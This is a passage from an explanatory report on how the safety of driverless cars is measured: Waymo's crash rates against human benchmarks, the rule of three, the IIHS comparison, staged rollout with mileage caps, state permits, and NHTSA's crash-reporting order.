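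Engineers can get more events to count by replaying near misses in simulation, as Waymo does before each release. Suppose a fleet has 40 near misses in a million miles, and engineers replay each one 100 times with slightly different speeds and timings. If 50 of the 4,000 replays end in a collision, the estimate is 40 × 50/4,000 = 0.5 collisions per million miles. This estimate is available long before engineers could count enough real collisions, but it depends on how they model the other people in the scene. If the simulated pedestrians always get out of the way in time, the estimate will be too low.

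Engineers judge whether a collision was avoidable by comparing the car with a reference driver model, which simulates how an attentive human would respond. Waymo calls its model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The builders of such a model must specify when the driver notices the danger, how long the response takes, and how hard the driver brakes or steers. Recordings of real drivers can help with all of these. The hardest part is deciding when an attentive person would have realised that something was wrong.

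A small difference in when braking starts can greatly change the impact speed. Waymo put the impact speed in the Santa Monica collision at under 6 mph for its car and about 14 mph for a modelled attentive driver. If both braked from 17 mph at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop, starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier would account for the whole difference.

NIEON can't serve as a benchmark for crash rates on the road either, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that attentive state. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposed methods for reducing road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

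### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a single event of some kind. The true rate may still be above zero, since the fleet could have been lucky. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

P(0) = e^(−λn)

A high rate would make a clean record very unlikely. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

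λ ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n miles, the rule of three gives about 3/n per mile as the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used an equivalent formula to calculate how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. Less serious events are more common, so testing their rates takes far fewer miles.

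| Event | Rate to beat | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Passing a stopped school bus | 1 per 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters |

These figures are minimums, and a single death would raise the first to about 435 million miles. Driving 275 million miles without a death would also show only that the cars are no worse than average. If they were really 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

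ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation for emergency braking systems that sometimes brake for no reason. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year to get the average distance between collisions, B. It can increase B by a safety factor. If test vehicles then drive about 3B without braking needlessly, the developer can be 95% confident that needless braking happens less than once per distance B on average. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the same method requires unfeasible test distances for highly automated cars.

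How reliably a self-driving car stops for school buses should be measured per encounter rather than per mile. To show with 95% confidence that its car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. Miles driven on freeways, late at night or during school holidays don't add to that count. If the fleet meets one stopped bus every 10,000 miles, it has to drive 30 million miles to reach 3,000 encounters, all with software that handles buses in the same way. The encounters should also vary, because 3,000 stops behind the same bus on the same street mostly test one situation. Simulation could supply the encounters overnight, but the result would then apply to the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate on the road.

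### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car. Phoenix accounts for 92.1 million of them, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82.4 million, Los Angeles for 67.1 million, Austin for 21.1 million and Atlanta for 8.6 million. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

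| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The first row is based on very few Waymo crashes. Waymo reports a 94.82% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts. The benchmark must therefore predict 55/0.9482 = 58 crashes, so Waymo had 3. The city figures imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

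A count of three can easily be high or low by chance. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the average count runs from 0.62 to 8.77. An average of 0.62 would produce three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 8.77 would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. The top of that range is still 85% below the benchmark, so chance doesn't explain the gap, though the true reduction could range from about 85% to 99%.

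The count may also rise, because Waymo lists a crash as unknown until it has the police report, and includes it in this category only if the report grades somebody's injury as incapacitating or fatal. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal filing about a crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed hit a stopped Waymo, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If that crash were counted as the fourth in this category, the top of the range would still be 82% below the benchmark.

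Waymo's figures show no sign that risk has shifted onto people outside the car. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 predicted by the benchmark. They had 9 that injured cyclists, compared with a predicted 65, and 8 that injured motorcyclists, compared with a predicted 43.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo derives its benchmark from public records in four steps:

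1. **Count crashed vehicles.** Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates and counts every passenger vehicle involved. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look much safer than they are, because two drivers often share one crash. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.
2. **Remove freeways.** Waymo excludes both the crashes and the miles on them.
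3. **Add unreported crashes.** Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to match. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. **Weight by area.** Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most.

Without the correction in the third step, the any-injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82%. Waymo can't correct for some other differences. For example, crash rates vary by time of day, but the public mileage data give only annual averages.

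Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its freeway mileage is still limited, so it gives no evidence that the cars are safe on freeways. The 271.3 million total may include some freeway miles, since Waymo describes it only as miles without a human driver. California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

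### Deaths

By early October 2026, three fatal crashes had involved Waymo's driverless cars, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times. All three Waymos were empty. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that human drivers ran into two of them from behind. The first was in stationary traffic in San Francisco in January 2025. The second was slowing to turn into a car park in Arizona later that year, and the crash killed a motorcyclist. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

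The total may have changed since then. On 16 November a car hit a stopped Waymo at high speed in Phoenix, and the car's driver went to hospital in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

The first two deaths occurred within Waymo's 271.3 million miles, a rate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The 95% Poisson interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a small fraction of the human rate of about 1.1 to more than double it.

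Leaving out crashes that Waymo didn't cause removes every death from the count. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But a fair comparison would also leave out crashes that human drivers didn't cause, which would lower the human rate and offset some of the benefit to Waymo.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports a less favourable calculation by Matthew Raifman of Berkeley. When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, it had been in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles, compared with one death per 80 million miles for the average American driver. By June 2026 Waymo had driven further with no more fatal crashes, and its rate was one per 136 million miles, which is better than average. Because the comparison reversed while the number of deaths stayed the same,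 it is too unstable to support either conclusion. It also counts each death fully against Waymo, even though the San Francisco crash involved at least five other vehicles.

Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, called Waymo's claim to be saving lives "hype". At the time the company was giving about 50,000 rides a week, and he estimated that it would need some 20 years without a death to show that it matched human drivers. He has since suggested that about 2 billion miles would allow a clear comparison. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would reach 2 billion around 2035, or sooner if the fleet grows. Zipper reports that Trent Victor, who directs Waymo's safety research, agrees that the company has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Waymo can support the broader claim about serious injuries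 and deaths together.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and incidents outside the study's scope, such as those in car parks, left 736. Operators had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers often don't report to the police, so the researchers read each account and kept only the 159 crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

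Over about 50 million miles, those cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
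| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |

Austin's result rests on two crashes and shows almost nothing. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either of two benchmarks, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which is used. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis work. Teoh and colleagues use police reports without adjustment, averaged over the whole urban area, and remove minor crashes from Waymo's count instead. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the first method and 76% fewer by the second.

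The study depends on the researchers' judgement of accounts that often lack detail, and its subgroups are small. For example, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo's advantage seems to vary by type of crash. A peer-reviewed 2025 paper by the company's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. The June 2026 data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a predicted 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

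*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of crashes of each type, across all operators including those that don't publish mileage, with the shares in a national sample of human crashes. The share involving a turn across another vehicle's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving a single vehicle was between 0.19 and 0.56 times. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front.

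The share of crashes in each category can't show whether a fleet is safe. A company whose cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers in every category would have the same mix of crash types as they do. The classification is also imperfect. A language model sorted the written reports into crash types, and its results matched the reports' own coded fields only 74% of the time. It tended to follow the operators' wording. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the rear-end result.

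### Disputes over the comparison

Critics object that Waymo's cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people at risk of injury. Koopman told Zipper that about half of the company's California mileage has nobody on board. A conventional taxi carries a driver and, half the time, a passenger, so on average it has three times as many occupants who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues confirm that this matters, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. Having nobody on board also doesn't protect pedestrians. Empty cars therefore explain part of the fall in injuries but not most of it.

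Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, objects that the cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Removing freeways from the benchmark partly answers this objection. But nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars and the human drivers may still be using different kinds of street.

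The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to build a benchmark of unimpaired drivers, but its study with the insurer Swiss Re did compare its vehicles with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, the study found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven vehicles of model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles of all ages. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of the difference in claims.

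Software changes make the failure rate harder to measure because the 271.3 million miles cover many releases. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo answers that it reviews every release before deployment and that splitting up the miles weakens the statistics. Splitting them does leave too few miles to compare death rates, but serious injuries can be assessed much sooner. By the rule of three, a new release needs about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it beats the human benchmark, a distance the fleet covered in less than four weeks at its early 2026 pace.

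The recent record is also good. Waymo's data to December 2025 also imply about three serious crashes, so the count has not risen over the roughly 100 million miles added since then. The benchmark predicts about 20 serious crashes over that distance. Waymo could publish results for each major release, but they would still reveal little about rare encounters, such as those with school buses, unless it counted those separately.

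Liu told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of autonomous vehicles' safety. Waymo points to its peer-reviewed papers and its downloadable data, which let outsiders repeat the calculations. The IIHS study, published six months after Zipper's article, answers much of Liu's objection, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on operators' own accounts. Modest errors in the mileage would not erase the 68% difference, because Waymo would have to have overstated its miles about threefold.

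Safer driving per mile may not mean fewer crashes if robotaxis add traffic. The effect depends on what share of their miles replaces human driving, so Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it claims that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. If its cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, they reduce the total as long as more than 18% of their miles replace human driving. A service that is empty half the time could still easily exceed that share if most of its riders would otherwise have taken a car. It would add crashes if nearly all of them would have walked or taken a train.

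### Operators that publish no mileage

None of these rates exist for Waymo's competitors. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Joseph Young, an IIHS spokesman, told Zipper there was too little data on Zoox's or Tesla's robotaxis to draw conclusions.

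Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox's vehicles from 2021 to 2024, with or without a safety driver. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, ten crashes would take about 2.5 million miles of driving. Zoox's record was better than the human average if its vehicles drove much more than that, and worse if they drove much less. The researchers want the government to require mileage reports by month and location, with separate figures for driverless and supervised operation. This would add little work for operators, since they already need to know where their vehicles have been. Until then, a low crash count from any operator other than Waymo may simply reflect low mileage.

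## Staged rollout: increasing exposure step by step

A developer cannot measure how often its cars fail without driving them, and every mile exposes people to failures that nobody has found yet. Staged rollout eases this conflict by expanding use in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. This limits the harm the cars can do if the developer's predictions are wrong, although it doesn't make them drive better.

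### Four ways to limit exposure

The expected number of harmful events is the rate at which they occur multiplied by exposure, usually miles driven. For a fleet that drives in several cities or conditions, the total is:

E = Σ λⱼ × mⱼ

Here λⱼ is the number of events per million miles in condition j, and mⱼ is the number of miles, in millions, that the fleet drives in that condition. When Waymo approves a software release, it also decides how to deploy it. Favarò and colleagues name four ways to keep the expected harm down through this decision.

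| Lever | What Waymo decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | Whether the release may drive in, for example, denser fog | Keeps out miles with a high or poorly known rate |
| Gradual release | How quickly the software spreads across the fleet and within each city | Keeps exposure small while the new software's rate is uncertain |
| Total mileage | The most miles the fleet may drive | Limits expected events even if the rate doesn't change |
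| Distribution | How many of those miles each city gets | Puts more miles where the rate is lower or better known |

Excluding a small share of miles can remove a lot of risk. Suppose a fleet drives 2% of its miles in dense fog, and has 0.5 serious events per million miles in fog but only 0.02 per million elsewhere. About a third of the expected events would then happen in fog.

Gradual release helps most when staff can spot trouble early. For example, a new release might have a defect that causes one serious event per 2 million miles, and staff might need a week to notice the first warning signs and withdraw it. If the whole fleet runs the release and drives 4 million miles that week, the company should expect two serious events. If only 5% of the cars run it, the company should expect 0.1. But if the only warning sign is a serious event, the smaller group will take ten weeks on average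 to produce one, and someone will still be hurt. Waymo therefore increases monitoring during the first part of a rollout to check whether the cars perform as predicted.

Favarò and colleagues illustrate distribution with two cities where rain falls within the permitted range but the weather in one is harder to predict. Waymo can allow fewer miles in the less predictable city, but it then learns more slowly about the city it understands least.

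### Calculating a mileage cap

Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a serious event. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles, with 95% confidence. If the company will accept at most 0.1 expected events a week, or one every ten weeks, it can work out the most that the fleet may drive:

weekly cap = 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33 million miles

The cap can rise as evidence accumulates, because more miles without an event lower the upper bound on the rate.

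| Miles driven | Serious events | Upper bound, per million miles | Weekly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 0.30 | 330,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.47 | 210,000 |
| 20 million | 0 | 0.15 | 670,000 |
| 20 million | 1 | 0.24 | 420,000 |
| 50 million | 0 | 0.06 | 1,670,000 |

A fleet that always drove up to its cap and had no serious events would double its total mileage about every 21 weeks. One serious event soon after the fleet reached 10 million miles would cut the cap by more than a third.

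At 10 million miles, the upper bound is still above Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The company couldn't yet claim to be safer than human drivers, but it could say how much harm it was risking while it gathered more evidence. The 95% figure applies only to a single calculation whose timing was fixed in advance. A company that recalculates every week and raises the cap whenever the result allows has more chances to be misled by a lucky run, so it should demand stronger evidence for each increase.

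Waymo has not published its caps or the calculations behind them.

### From a safety driver to the public

Most developers of driverless cars expand testing and access in similar stages. At first, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. Then the cars drive without one, usually carrying employees. Invited members of the public ride next, followed by anyone with the app. Medical AI goes through roughly equivalent stages, with a silent trial in place of the safety driver.

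Each step tests something new. Supervised driving can reveal mistakes before they cause harm, but engineers have to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Removing the driver tests safe stops and remote assistance under real conditions. Carrying invited riders tests how the system handles ordinary passenger behaviour, such as leaving a door open or asking to stop in an awkward place.

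For pedestrians, the risk per mile changes most when the driver leaves the car. Whether the passenger is an employee or a paying customer hardly affects that risk, so the later steps protect pedestrians only if the company also keeps total mileage low.

California law requires a version of this staged rollout. The state's DMV announced the current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A developer needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy the vehicles outside a testing programme. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the new rules do not change the separate requirements that the state's Public Utilities Commission sets for robotaxi companies.

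| Vehicle | Test miles at each of the two testing stages | Further test miles to change the permit's operating parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Most cars | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The developer must drive these miles throughout the intended operational design domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a description of the safety case and a year of data on crashes, hard braking and, for vehicles that need no driver, times they became immobilised. Truck developers may count some miles from other states if they supply the same reports on them, but they must complete at least 100,000 driverless miles in California before they first deploy.

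Meeting the mileage thresholds proves little about serious harm. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car with three times that crash rate would still have a 57% chance. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) raises the same objection and notes that no other state makes permits depend on a specific number of test miles.

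The miles are more useful for finding common problems. A car that brakes hard or gets stuck every few hundred miles will do so many times in 50,000. The department can ask for more information before it grants a permit. It can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it, so the state can restrict a rollout in much the same ways as Waymo's own managers can.

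### How operators have opened their services

The main American operators have used different ladders, and outsiders have had very different powers to stop them.

| Rollout | Earlier step | Opening | Outside permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways | Employees in driverless cars, Phoenix, January 2024 | Public, November 2025 | State permits in California |
| Waymo in Miami | Driverless cars without public riders, November 2025 | Public, January 2026 | No equivalent of California's permits |
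| Aurora, Dallas to Houston | Freight with a driver aboard, from 2021 | Driverless freight, May 2025 | No state permit needed then |
| Tesla Model Y in Austin | Supervised testing | Invited riders with an employee in the passenger seat, June 2025 | No state permit needed then |
| Tesla Cybercab in Austin | Road tests and employee rides, spring 2026 | Paid rides, September 2026 | Texas authorisation |
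| Zoox in Las Vegas | Employee rides in California, from 2023 | Free public rides, September 2025 | Federal exemption |

Waymo expanded most slowly onto freeways. California's Public Utilities Commission cleared it to carry passengers on them in March 2024, but the company waited 20 months before offering freeway rides to the public, so its own requirements were stricter than the state's. It later allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

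The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo paused freeway trips in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites, and that California barred its cars from freeways in November. In nearly two years of earlier employee rides, Waymo had either missed this weakness or not learned how often it would matter once many more cars were on the road.

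Waymo has launched faster in newer cities. It operated in four cities in May 2025 and 13 areas by November 2026, and in Miami it began public rides only about two months after its first driverless operation. A shorter rollout is reasonable if most of what the company learned elsewhere still applies.

Aurora took about four years to go from supervised freight to its first driverless loads, and completed its safety case for the route before the launch. By then its supervised trucks had covered about 3 million miles, several times what California now requires. Weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks. No regulator had asked for this, and Aurora maintained that the system didn't need an observer. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora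 was among the first companies to receive a permit to test heavy trucks in California.

Tesla put more than 40 Cybercabs into service in limited parts of Austin on 3 September 2026. Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* explains that Texas had required operators to obtain authorisation since 28 May. An operator must declare that its vehicles comply with federal rules, carry insurance and a data recorder, and ensure they can reach a minimal risk condition. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if vehicles endanger the public, but it has no equivalent of California's mileage stages.

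The production Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so it cannot carry a conventional safety driver. Tesla has to collect evidence from supervised driving in Model Ys or modified test vehicles, and justify applying it to the production Cybercab. The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reports that some of Tesla's Model Y taxis still had safety monitors in October.

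One day after the launch, NHTSA said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). Its investigation concerns how Tesla certified that a car without manual controls meets federal standards, not how well the car drives, so even a favourable outcome would add little to the evidence on crashes.

Zoox's robotaxi also lacks manual controls, and the company had certified that it met federal safety standards. NHTSA investigated and, in August 2025, granted an exemption for demonstrations on condition that Zoox stop claiming compliance. The exemption did not let Zoox charge fares, so Zoox had less reason to expand quickly.

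A small fleet exposes few people but also produces little evidence. If 40 Cybercabs each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 28,000 miles a week. They would pass 50,000 miles in less than two weeks but take about ten years to reach the 14 million miles without a serious injury needed to show they beat the human benchmark. Tesla will therefore have to decide on expansion long before the Cybercab's own record can show how safe it is. It will have to base that decision on near misses, simulation and experience with other vehicles, and it has published too little about these for outsiders to judge the decision.

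### Evidence from another city

Insurers face a similar problem when they price insurance for robotaxis in a city where the cars have never driven. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 reported Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, including minor ones and those that other drivers caused.

Part of the analysis uses a standard insurance method, which blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

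blended rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z is the credibility weight, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with mileage. It is low when a city's record is too short or too erratic to trust by itself. The average rate across the four cities was 5.59 crashes per million miles.

| City | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate, per million miles | Credibility weight | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
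| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that a city's own record counts for half only after about 56 million miles. Serious crashes are much rarer than the crashes in this sample, so estimating their rate city by city would take far longer.

The gap between cities is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Jang had to estimate local mileage from each city's share of all miles up to December 2025, which understates mileage in cities where the fleet was growing quickly. Waymo's figures imply that its Austin cars drove about 10 million miles in the first half of 2026, more than Jang estimated for all eleven months. If the true mileage for the eleven months was twice Jang's estimate, Austin's rate would be about 5 instead of 10.

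Jang also tested whether similar cities have similar crash rates, measuring similarity with data on roads, population, land use and human crashes. Austin and Phoenix were the closest match among the cities where Waymo was already operating, scoring 0.91 out of 1, yet they had the highest and lowest estimated crash rates.

To check the method, Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. Applying a single average rate worked badly. Models that allowed for differences between cities did much better, but adding the similarity scores brought no clear improvement. In simulations where similarity did matter, detecting the benefit reliably took about twelve cities. Waymo now has 13 operating areas, though the newer ones have much less mileage.

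Predictions for new cities were very uncertain. The top of the 95% interval was about 19 times the bottom for Denver and about 250 times for Miami. Local driving narrowed the range only gradually. If the first million miles in Miami produced no crashes, the central estimate would fall by more than half, but if they produced three, it would roughly triple.

A good record elsewhere is therefore a reason to enter a new city, but a poor basis for starting there with a large fleet. Jang acknowledges that the similarity measure may miss hazards specific to driverless cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Human drivers may cope easily with a road layout that the software handles badly, and their crash records would then not reveal the problem. The same caution applies within a city when cars move from surface streets to freeways.

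### New software and larger fleets

A software update can also make old evidence less relevant. When Waymo reviews a release, it uses data from earlier versions only where they remain "behaviorally relevant", and how much it relies on them may depend on how much has changed. Suppose a fleet has driven 50 million miles without a serious event, and engineers judge that half of those miles still apply to the new release. The upper bound on the serious-event rate then doubles from 0.06 to 0.12 per million miles, and the weekly cap in the earlier example falls from 1.67 million miles to about 830,000.

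No formula determines whether half is the right share. A small map correction might leave almost all the evidence valid, while a new method of recognising pedestrians could make much of it irrelevant to the events that matter most. Outsiders can't check these judgements from public crash reports, because the reports don't identify most individual updates. Jang found only three software versions in them, and one accounted for about 99% of the crashes.

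A larger fleet also encounters rare events more often, even if the software and its failure rate stay the same. A failure that happens once in 50 million miles would occur about once every 34 years with the 40 Cybercabs in the example above, but about every three months in Waymo's fleet, which drove roughly 3.8 million miles a week in early 2026.

Some failures will therefore first appear after a company has expanded, which doesn't prove that the cars have become worse. The Los Angeles Times reported that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles fell. The rate is the better measure of how well the cars drive, but the total determines how many people get hurt and how often emergency crews have to respond. To hold the total steady while doubling its mileage, a company has to halve the rate.

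### Pressure on the gates

A gate limits risk only if the company is willing to delay expansion until it passes. Companies have strong reasons to keep expanding, since new cities bring revenue and investors compare fleet sizes. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was expanding quickly before California suspended its driverless permits in 2023.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told analysts in October 2026 that the company wanted the approvals to deploy Cybercabs "as fast as we can produce them", The Standard reports. Lars Moravy, its head of vehicle engineering, hoped to get the first ones to customers by the end of the year, but said Tesla would start small and learn from managing cars in customers' hands, which is a form of staged rollout. Factory output and a calendar date are poor criteria for expanding a rollout, however, because neither depends on how safely the cars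 drive. Selling cars would also weaken Tesla's control over where and how far they travel, unless it kept the power to impose limits through software.

The safety targets Waymo sets in advance offer some protection, but its own staff choose them and judge the results. Before each expansion, the company could publish the mileage it will allow and the results that would make it stop, so that outsiders could more easily spot if it later relaxed those limits.

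State permits add a check that the company doesn't control, but they are also subject to political pressure. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued over California's new rules for driverless trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. In the other direction, Sidley reports that the SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would stop states from restricting driverless systems in interstate commerce if the manufacturer has developed a safety case. Such a law might end California's mileage stages, which would give companies more control over when to expand.

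## Incident reporting

Staged rollout limits harm only if someone who can stop the rollout learns about failures. Operators usually learn first, from their cars' cameras and logs, while regulators and the public rely heavily on what operators tell them. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order.

### Which crashes companies have to report

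The version in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It works as follows:

1. **NHTSA names the companies.** The order binds only the manufacturers and operators on its list, 106 of them by May 2026. They include makers of Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises, as well as ADS developers. Individual owners have no duty to report.
2. **A company learns of a possible crash.** Any source counts, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company can't wait until it has verified the claim.
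3. **The company checks the definition.** A crash is a physical impact on a public road that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. The system must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end.
4. **Severity sets the deadline.** The company has five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. For an ADS, a vehicle being towed away also counts. Less serious ADS crashes are due by the 15th of the following month.
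5. **The company sends updates.** If it learns something materially new about a five-day crash, it has until the 15th of the next month to file an updated report.

An automated car counts as involved in a crash if its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision, even if the car itself touched nothing.

| Event | Report due |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian, who walks away | Five days |
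| A robotaxi brakes suddenly, two cars behind it collide, and a truck tows one away | Five days |
| A robotaxi backs into a post and does $600 of damage | Next month |
| Another driver scrapes a waiting robotaxi and does $600 of damage | None |
| A robotaxi passes a school bus that is loading children, and hits nobody | None |

NHTSA removes personal information from the reports and publishes them on its website, with monthly updates. Companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Outsiders need these items to link a crash to a software release or to test a company's claims about its operating limits. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Austin. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation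 per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What changed in 2025

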